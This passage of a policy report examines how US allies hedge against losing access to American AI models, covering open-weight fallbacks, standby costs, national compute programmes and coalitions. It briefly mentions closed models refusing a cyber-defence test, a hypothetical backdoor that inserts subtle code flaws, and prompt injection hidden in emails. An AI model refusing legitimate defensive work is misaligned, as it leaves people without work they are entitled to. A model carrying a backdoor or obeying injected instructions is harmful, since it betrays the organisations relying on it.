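Moonshot put a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, online in October and released its weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on that index before.

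Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra did not last. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. New American models had come out and Artificial Analysis had revised its index, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. Still, a company that downloaded the best open-weight model in November had a backup that was noticeably weaker relative to the best closed models by December.

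K3.1 Pro may also be a poor choice for security teams. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. This makes the model safer to publish, but it also means the July results for Kimi K3 may not apply to K3.1 Pro.

On 29 October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which gave Europe a stronger option of its own. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, considers it the best open-weight model from outside China but average overall, behind the frontier closed models and the leading Chinese open models.

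Mistral's model did better on cyber defence. Mistral reports that it scored 51 percent on an Artificial Analysis test of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws, against 41 for Kimi K3 and 57 for the best Chinese model in its comparison. Several leading closed models scored near zero on one part of the test because they refused the task. A bank's security team might therefore find Mistral's model more useful for this work than a stronger American one.

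By November, an ally that did not want a Chinese backup could use a European one if it accepted somewhat less general ability. A downloaded American model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Reflection's Beam 1.0, would also work. However, Nvidia has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron, so choosing an American model does not entirely avoid Chinese technology.

The licences also differ. Mistral lets anyone use Large 4 commercially, but a company needs a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. A city could run the model for its own staff, but a cloud company would have to negotiate with Mistral before hosting it for ten cities.

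### The risks of a Chinese copy

Orange compared running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The most common worry, that data will be sent abroad, applies to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's hosted services but not to a model running on the buyer's premises. AISI also lists keeping data in-house as an advantage, and adds that the developer can no longer change or withdraw the buyer's copy.

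Unlike a painting, a model inside a company may read confidential documents, suggest software changes and operate other programs. If its developer had trained it to insert a subtle flaw in certain circumstances, the buyer could not find this by reading the weights, and tests might not trigger it. The American and British evaluations of Kimi K3 did not look for such hidden behaviour. Keeping the model off the internet would stop it from sending documents out, but would not prevent an employee from accepting flawed code.

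A more ordinary danger is that outsiders can manipulate the model. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email, and the model might follow them when an employee asks for a summary. In July, F5, a company that sells security products, rated models' resistance to such tricks in *Chinese open-weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards*. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93, while two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2, scored 81 and 47. A blanket rule about Chinese models would miss large differences between them, so a buyer has to judge each model separately.

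Open weights also help attackers. AISI warns that once a developer has released them, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor or recall the copies. An ally that refuses to use Kimi K3 still faces this risk, because criminals can download the model anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards services with less oversight. This seems right for an ordinary business cut off from Fable, but it is a weaker argument for publishing a model that can carry out a network attack by itself.

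Woodward and Rogoyski's main safeguards are to give a model access only to the systems it needs, separate it from the rest of the network, make its permissions easy to revoke, and record what it does. These safeguards would work for a model from any country.

### Governments begin to limit the fallback

Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices days later. Italy objected to the hosted service, so its objection would not apply to a copy of the model running on a server in Milan.

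American companies protested in July 2026 after reports that Washington was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter on behalf of 179 start-up founders and companies, followed by a statement from a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral. The group argued that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the opposite.

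In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert point out that the order left unclear whether it covered models other companies had built from DeepSeek's. The order does not stop a German company from using DeepSeek at home, but the company may have to keep DeepSeek out of any software it sells to American agencies. Washington could also try to restrict the use of Chinese models abroad, as it did with Huawei's AI chips.

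Beijing could also restrict supply. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm was overblown, since the proposal would automatically approve open-source technology, but it would create a system that Beijing could later tighten. Existing copies would still work if either government imposed limits, though using them could raise legal problems.

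Reiners expects Europeans to find Chinese open-weight models hard to resist because they are cheap and perform well. He calls the timing unfortunate, since the EU had only recently come to share American worries about Chinese technology. The June directive gave European companies a new reason to use the suppliers that Washington most wanted them to avoid.

### When a standby pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how likely a cutoff has to be before a standby is worth its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company loses €2 million a day without its main model, and that a standby costs €5 million a year and avoids 60 percent of the loss.

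A cutoff as long as the one in June would cost the company 18 × €2 million = €36 million, and the standby would save 60 percent of that, or €21.6 million. The standby is worth its yearly cost of €5 million if the chance of such a cutoff in a given year is more than 5 / 21.6, or about 23 percent, which is roughly one cutoff every four years.

| Length of cutoff | Loss without a standby | Loss avoided | Break-even yearly chance |
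|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | €8 million | €4.8 million | Does not pay even if certain |
| 18 days | €36 million | €21.6 million | 23% |
| 30 days | €60 million | €36 million | 14% |
| 90 days | €180 million | €108 million | 5% |
| 180 days | €360 million | €216 million | 2% |

The table overstates the value of preparing for very long cutoffs, because a company can also build a standby after the cutoff begins. If that took 30 days, preparing early would save money only during those 30 days, and the break-even chance would stay at around 14 percent however long the cutoff lasted. Building a standby might take much longer if many companies were seeking servers at once, which would strengthen the case for preparing early.

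Cheaper precautions are easier to justify. If a second contract and a gateway cost €500,000 a year and also avoided 60 percent of the loss, they would break even if the yearly chance of an 18-day cutoff were just over 2 percent. They would have worked in June, when only one company's models went offline. The extra €4.5 million for a full standby would mainly protect against an order covering several American suppliers at once, which has not happened.

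A company can also use the standby between cutoffs. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. If savings on routine work reduced the standby's net cost from €5 million to €2 million a year, the chance of an 18-day cutoff at which the standby breaks even would fall from 23 to 9 percent.

Nobody knows how likely another cutoff is. Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown because Washington can pressure allies in less self-destructive ways than shutting down its most profitable companies' services. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Reiners has a good argument that deliberate coercion is unlikely, but he also describes the June directive as a hasty reaction to a security problem. Another bypass could provoke another such reaction, which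 would cost the insurer in Denmark as much as a deliberate cutoff.

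## 2025 to 2026: building computing power and models at home

A standby model protects an ally only if someone keeps training newer models and the ally has chips to run them on. Allied governments have been funding both at home, most of them since well before the June directive. By late 2026 they had announced much more than they had built, and nearly everything they had built ran on American chips.

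### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for everyone else. Many writers still give the two countries a combined 90 percent, which comes from a May 2025 Epoch AI estimate. That estimate covered large clusters rather than all AI chips, so the difference between 90 percent and the newer total of about 82 percent does not mean that allies have been catching up.

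Europe's share of the world's computing power has probably been shrinking. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at roughly 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. Known and announced projects would raise European capacity from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, but the forecast still shows Europe's share peaking at 8 percent in 2028 and then falling to slightly above 5 percent, because the rest of the world is also building quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so an ally that buys the same amount every year falls steadily behind.

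These shares also overstate what allies control, because a chip in Frankfurt counts towards Europe's share even if its owner has to obey orders from the US government. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of it is in allied countries.

The Carnegie Endowment reported in June that America's biggest technology companies were expected to spend about $670 billion on computing power in 2026, or 2 percent of US economic output. No allied government has a comparable budget for computing power.

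The cost of training a frontier model also keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it grows 3.5 times a year. However, Poleg's analysis of Epoch's database in *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive known training run costs only about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, which is roughly a doubling each year. Companies reveal little about their newest models, so the database may be missing the most expensive runs.

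Suppose an ally matched the frontier in 2026 with a $500 million training run. To stay level, it would need $1 billion in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 if costs doubled every year, or $1.75 billion and about $6.1 billion if they grew 3.5-fold each year. Both estimates cover only the hardware and energy for the final run, so the ally would also have to pay for researchers and failed experiments.

American AI companies do not yet face much competition from allied countries. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Mistral Large 4, the best open-weight model from an allied country, ranks below the leading Chinese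 ones, so it is probably more than four months behind overall, though it is hard to say how much more. A gap of eight months, for example, would mean that an American company reached the same level eight months earlier and has since moved on, so Mistral would not necessarily catch up in eight months.

### What the CNAS index counts

The most detailed public list of government efforts to close this gap is CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026, which covers 184 projects outside the United States and China. The projects are in 67 countries, but 40 percent of those countries have only one project, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

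To enter the list, a project has to pass three tests, which CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets out:

- The government has made a documented commitment, such as a law, contract or grant, and has contributed money or another resource. Praise from a minister is not enough.
- The project explicitly treats domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset.
- It involves a real investment in computing power, models or data. If the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for computing power or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

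The index leaves out companies' projects that have no government backing, and it leaves out governments that only buy ordinary commercial AI services. It includes projects that a government has formally announced but not started.

These rules make the total a poor guide to strength. A €25 million addition to a French supercomputer, with 112 American chips, and a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi, with more than 4,000, each count as one project. An EU programme can appear once for the EU and again for each country that hosts part of it. The total also rises when researchers find older projects. The first edition, in April, had 139 projects (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). The August edition had 45 more, but governments launched only 41 in the first half of the year, so at least four of the additions must have been older.

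Investment is even harder to compare. CNAS finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, but its totals combine early plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because government documents do not consistently separate them. Working computers and published models are therefore better evidence of what a country has built than its budget is.

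The index is more useful for showing who supplies these projects. More than three-fifths name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, or about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. A national data centre can free a ministry from an American cloud company, but CNAS points out that the ministry then depends on American chips, though these keep working after a cutoff.

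The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the two editions. Governments may be relying less on foreign partners, or they may just be disclosing fewer of them.

### Six programmes

The EU has the largest target. In February 2025, the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. This includes €20 billion for very large AI data centres it calls "gigafactories". Woodward and Rogoyski describe plans for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Five sites would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in Colossus 2, a single American data centre owned by SpaceXAI.

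The EU helped to fund a smaller machine that is already working, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, although researchers in many fields share it. The Commission's technology sovereignty package, which it was preparing long before June 2026, changes the law on cloud services, AI and chips. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Legislation can make that easier, but it cannot supply the chips.

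France relies mostly on private money. In February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, largely pledged by companies and foreign investors. The clearest result so far is Mistral's Large 4, which the company trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, as Maier reports. If 100,000 chips and their data centre cost $3 billion to $5 billion, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, a cluster of 3,800 chips would cost roughly $110 million to $190 million. Mistral's largest outside shareholder is ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025, but Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also own shares.

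The British government has built more than most. It promised £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaflops within a year of the expansion plan's publication in January 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) Most of that increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips that the previous government ordered in 2023. Britain has since added a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan, which includes a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030. A group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI and planned to release it in late 2026. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

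In November 2024, Japan's government announced ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support by 2030, but this figure needs the most caution because it covers chip factories as well as AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's approach as a "selective fallback", in which the country develops domestic models and computing power for particular needs but keeps buying from abroad. ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer for AI with 6,128 Nvidia chips, has run since January 2025. The government also subsidises computing time for companies that train models, including Preferred Networks, which published the weights of its PLaMo-100B model in 2024.

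South Korea has put unusual emphasis on training models from scratch. Its science ministry set up a competition in 2025 to develop national models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. One of the remaining teams, led by SK Telecom, had published a model called A.X K1 under a licence that allows commercial use. According to CNAS, SK Telecom paid for the chips itself, starting with 1,024 Nvidia H200s and expanding to 1,536, and the main training took about 73 days.

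The published details make it possible to estimate how large this effort was. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

This is a fiftieth of the threshold above which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed models, and about a fifth of CSIS's estimate for leading models of GPT-4's generation. South Korea can therefore train a large model without foreign weights, but American companies had passed this scale of training by 2023. In October 2025, Nvidia and the Korean government announced that South Korea would receive more than 260,000 Nvidia chips over several years. The chips would greatly expand what Korean developers could attempt, but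 also make them much more dependent on Nvidia.

Canada began early, setting aside C$2 billion over five years for computing power in its 2024 budget. The 2025 budget added about C$926 million for public AI infrastructure. The first large award, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses. Cohere was to spend it on computing power in a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. The arrangement supports a Canadian developer and keeps the machines in Canada, but the US government could give orders to the company operating them. Cohere has published the weights of several models, including Command A in 2025, although its licence for that model did not allow free commercial use.

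| Ally | Announced | Running | Model released | Main American dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 billion target; four or five gigafactories | JUPITER, about 24,000 chips | EuroLLM, a small EU-funded model | Nvidia chips |
| France | €109 billion, mostly private | Mistral's 3,800 chips used for Large 4 | Mistral Large 4 | Nvidia chips; some of Mistral's capital |
| Britain | £2 billion for computing power; £500 million fund; £1.1 billion hardware plan | 21 exaflops, mostly Isambard-AI | National model planned for late 2026 | Nvidia chips |
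| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 chips | PLaMo-100B | Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 chips | SK Telecom's 1,536 chips used for A.X K1 | A.X K1 | Nvidia chips |
| Canada | C$2 billion, then C$926 million | Up to C$240 million awarded to Cohere | Command A | Nvidia chips; CoreWeave's data centre |

The third column gives only examples of machines, and companies in all six places run other chips, but the last column would look much the same in a longer table. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, so an ally that wants to avoid Nvidia will usually end up with another American supplier.

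### What changed after June

None of the large budgets in the table was a response to the June directive. The EU, French, Japanese and Canadian programmes all date from 2024 or 2025, and Britain launched the £500 million fund in April 2026. The British hardware plan came out in June, but officials could hardly have designed a programme of that size in the few days after the directive.

The CNAS data show the same timing. Governments launched 51 projects in the second half of 2025, more than in any other half-year, and 41 in the first half of 2026. The data end in June, so they cannot show whether the shutdown sped up new launches. But CNAS says some countries train models from scratch because they worry about being cut off, which suggests that this worry predates the shutdown.

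At the G7 summit, days after the directive, Macron promised more money for French AI. When Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October, it was courting businesses worried about losing access to closed models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. But Mistral had announced plans for its own computing centre in June 2025, a year before the shutdown, so the directive gave it a better sales argument for something it was already building.

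### Running models and training them

Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that a country with little AI industry cannot train frontier models but can afford to run capable models on machines it controls. In their view, the costs of training keep compounding, and such a country would also need gigawatts of power and researchers it does not have. They cite analysts who think that most of the economic value, and nearly all the legal exposure, comes from running models, although most of the announced money goes towards training.

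They propose a strategy with several layers, so that a country still has something to fall back on if one of them fails:

1. Negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction and advance consultation.
2. Build domestic computing power to run models for government and critical infrastructure. They put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
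3. Store open-weight models locally, and adapt some to national languages for less than $10 million each.
4. Share larger facilities with other countries.
5. Train and keep people who can test and operate models, at tens of millions of dollars a year.
6. Keep investing in basic cyber security, which they think gives a poorer country more protection for its money than training a model would.

The figures are rough, but a quick calculation supports the claim that the second layer is affordable. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the data centre, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A country with $100 million could build 30 to 50 such installations, although it would also have to pay for electricity and staff. They could keep a health service or a tax authority working, but would not serve a whole economy.

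Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, which is well below the frontier but already does useful work. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. For this task, the canton gave up very little by choosing a model under Swiss control.

Two parts of the strategy are weaker. The first layer depends on Washington, which by December 2026 had given no ally a public guarantee. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical", and no amount of British spending on chips would remove it. The second and third layers depend on someone continuing to publish good open-weight models. If Chinese developers stopped, a country that could run models but not train them would depend on Mistral or an American company continuing to publish them. This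 is the best reason for at least some allies to keep training their own.

### Could Europe afford a frontier model?

Woodward and Rogoyski go further and say that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. This is hard to dispute as a description of 2026, but cost is a much smaller obstacle for the EU as a whole than for a single country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion, which is close to 2 percent of Canada's annual economic output but only about 0.2 percent of the EU's.

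Some Europeans have therefore proposed a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The EU could pay that if its members agreed. The money would buy roughly one gigawatt-scale data centre, about the size of the largest American sites today, and leave little for researchers' salaries.

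Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Europe has about half as much as China. If Europe doubled its share and concentrated it in one or two laboratories, it might get similarly close to the frontier. However, China has many more experienced AI developers, and American companies own much of Europe's computing power and use it for their own customers.

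Time may be a bigger problem than money. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a data centre gets electricity affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. In its model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. If 27 governments spent two years choosing a location and two more building, the site would open four years after planning began, and training costs might have grown 16-fold to 150-fold by then.

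Even a well-run European project would need a new generation of American chips every year or two, and the US government could refuse to license their export. The EU could probably afford to train a frontier model once, but under present conditions it could not stay at the frontier without American permission.

Staying several months behind the frontier is much cheaper than matching it, because better methods alone halve the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026. Mistral, a European company, already follows the frontier with a few thousand chips. More public money could plausibly shorten its delay, and would protect against a future in which nobody else publishes a good open-weight model.

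### Austria's proposal to attract Anthropic

If Europe cannot easily build a frontier AI laboratory, it could try to attract one. Austria reportedly urged the EU to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe (Toma, 2026, *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*). Toma links the idea to the June shutdown and to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Supporters think Europe's legal stability would appeal to a company in that position, although people had said for years that European regulation would drive such companies away.

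Toma objects that even if Anthropic moved its offices, employees and headquarters, it would still need American chips and cloud services, and Washington would only have to restrict one of them. American companies already have around 70 percent of Europe's cloud market.

American law would be an obstacle too. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June directive covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. Even if Anthropic had been running Fable in a data centre in Vienna, it would have needed a licence to offer the model to Austrians, and customers there would have lost access on the same evening as everyone else. A European office could still bring jobs, research and closer contact with regulators.

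## 2025 to 2026: attempts by middle powers to act together

Few allies could pay for a frontier AI industry alone, so some middle powers have tried to share the work. Middle powers are states with significant economic or technical strength that do not host a leading frontier developer. During 2025 and 2026, Canada, Britain, Germany and the EU signed several AI agreements with one another. By early December 2026, Canadian researchers could apply for time on European supercomputers, and Canada and Germany had promised to support a company formed from a Canadian and a German AI developer. Most of the other plans were still proposals.

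### What Canada and the EU agreed

Canada and the EU began by exchanging information. Their Digital Partnership Council first met in Montréal on 8 December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting* (2025). The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a memorandum covering basic research, AI standards and regulation, and the use of AI in important industries.

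The relationship became more ambitious in September 2026, when Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted Canada to become the EU's first associate member. Smith (2026), in *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces*, reports that this surprised officials on both sides, since no such status existed. At a summit in Montréal on 30 October, the two sides launched an "Alliance for the Future" with more than twenty measures. Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that only three of the technology measures had moved beyond the proposal stage:

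- Canada joined EuroHPC, the programme through which European countries jointly fund supercomputers.
- The two sides finished negotiating a digital trade agreement, which has not yet taken effect.
- They also finished negotiating an agreement between their competition authorities.

Only EuroHPC gives Canadians more computing power. Its network has 14 supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). The EU and seven of its members had committed €1.5 billion to build or expand such machines, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Canada is planning its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme and is open to linking it to the European network, but had not yet chosen a builder.

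A Canadian university could use JUPITER to train a medium-sized model or adapt an open-weight one. But a Toronto hospital that lost access to its American model would need a replacement the same day, and could not rely on a shared research machine that requires an application.

The leaders also promised joint work on cloud services, computing power and models, and took the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. About 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. Scott thinks the wider plans could require tens of billions of dollars and shared technical rules that may be hard to write into national law.

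The joint statement, the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), names the United States once, where the leaders regret American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, although Scott writes that neither side referred explicitly to the country. The leaders described their efforts as complementing relations with other like-minded partners, which fits hedging better than a break with Washington.

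### Germany, Britain and a merged company

Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI on 14 February 2026 and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). By November they had also agreed to invest in LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Montréal, and to support Cohere after its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

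McLauchlan describes the merger as Cohere effectively acquiring Aleph Alpha. Canada announced on 29 October that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere. This goes further than most of the declarations because a single company, with customers in both countries, is responsible for delivering a product. However, the American company CoreWeave owns the Canadian data centre that Ottawa is helping Cohere pay for.

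Other agreements concern safety more than access. Canada and Britain renewed a partnership on AI security on 13 October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), published on 9 November, reaffirmed the signatories' interest in AI that is "widely available to all".

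The largest shared investment is within the EU. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, up from the four or five it first planned. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. The first sites are unlikely to open before mid-2028. Allies have made less progress on shared models. EuroLLM is small, and the "CERN for AI" is still a proposal.

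### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking a much wider agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. It will hold the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised in September 2026 to use it to broker a global deal on AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, No 10's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for it:

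1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these principles would prevent the United States from cutting off an ally, and the fourth could support a restriction. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". The US government had a similar aim in June, when it decided for itself which actors were good.

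Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. This could help an ally with no testers of its own, and much sooner than the compact could, since G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026)). But the institute cannot test a new American model without access to it. The British Budget added £500 million for British programmes to test frontier AI, improve cyber defences and protect public services, but this money does not fund the compact.

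G20 members have already been reluctant to accept common rules. In a statement on 2 September, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" (G20, 2026). They also encouraged members to promote access to trustworthy AI models, but did not require them to. Burnham has some support from AI companies, however, whose leaders told him that governments needed to intervene.

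| Initiative | Date announced | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada joins EuroHPC | 30 October 2026 | €1.5 billion committed earlier by the EU and seven members | Canada is a member and its researchers can apply |
| Canada-EU digital trade agreement | 30 October 2026 | Not a spending programme | Negotiated, not in force |
| Canada as EU associate member | September 2026 | Undecided | Terms due by the 2027 summit |
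| Support for Cohere and Aleph Alpha | October and November 2026 | Up to C$1.6 billion from Canada | Investment announced |
| EU gigafactories | Tender on 30 July 2026 | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private sought | No site expected before mid-2028 |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November 2026 | No separate fund announced | Four principles for discussion |

### The Brookings proposal

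In September 2026, the Washington think tank Brookings published *Middle power AI agency*, which makes a detailed case for acting together. It argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea need enough alternatives at important layers of the AI stack that losing one supplier does not force them to accept another government's terms. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole stack, but argues that they do not need to.

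Brookings calls this "modular sovereignty". Members would share the most expensive things, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would keep buying American technology and use Chinese open-weight models where that was safe.

The plan concentrates on physical AI, meaning AI that runs robots and industrial machinery, because American companies are less dominant there. China is very strong in this field and installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price and recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may pay more for a system under a government they trust.

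A first joint project could build on Noetra, a Japanese company with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American export policy. It does not expect its robotics model until around 2030, and a model for factory robots would be little help to a bank that had lost access to Mythos and needed to find flaws in its software.

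Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It suggests filling part of the gap with government purchases. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Committing 1 percent of that would give suppliers €20 billion of orders a year, twice the public money available for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against these orders, and governments would not need to agree on a new EU tax or joint debt.

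This is the most practical part of the proposal, but governments could not redirect the money freely. Much of it already pays for things like roads and medicines, and world trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security. Public bodies might also have to accept a more expensive or less capable product.

Brookings draws a lesson from two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus had a company responsible for building aircraft, its own capital and binding orders from airlines, and it became a global competitor. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a European cloud network, had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. It did not produce a rival to the American cloud companies. By this standard, the merged Cohere is more promising than the Sovereign Technology Alliance.

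In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) similarly argues that middle powers gain more influence by forming small groups whose members have complementary strengths than by trying to become independent.

### Lithography, materials and memory

The United States also depends on its allies for Dutch lithography machines, German optics, Japanese chip materials and Korean memory. In theory, an ally could threaten to withhold one of these unless Washington guaranteed it access to American models. No ally had publicly done so by early December 2026, although a private threat might leave no record.

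The Netherlands could refuse export licences for ASML machines bound for American factories. Machines already installed would keep working, so the damage would grow over months or years as factories failed to expand. An 18-day shutdown would end before any chip shortage became noticeable. The ban would also put ASML's American sales at risk when its Chinese business is already restricted. Washington could respond by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines. Extending the ban to TSMC in Taiwan would eventually reduce the supply of AI chips that Europe itself buys.

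Japan makes much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers need to print circuits. Factories use it up continuously, so a shortage would affect them sooner than a ban on new machines would. But when Japan tightened controls on photoresist and two other chip materials going to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, South Korea funded domestic production and looked for other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but they gave Korean companies a lasting reason to buy less from Japan.

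South Korea may have the fastest-acting leverage. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to work at full speed, and Nvidia could not easily replace them as suppliers. If they withheld it, however, they would lose some of their most valuable sales and might permanently lose those customers to Micron, their American competitor. South Korea would also risk losing the roughly 260,000 Nvidia chips that its government and companies expect to receive. Like Japan, it relies on American troops for its defence, so a dispute over AI could endanger its security as well as its trade.

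Brookings argues that allies should not treat these supplies as "instruments of pressure", because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It says Washington could retaliate even against a carefully presented coalition, for example by placing new licence conditions on AI chips, setting stricter terms for cloud customers or applying pressure through security relationships.

These assets have had some value even without a threat. Japan and the Netherlands won an exemption from American equipment controls in December 2024, but neither has obtained a promise of access to models.

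### Why allies contribute too little

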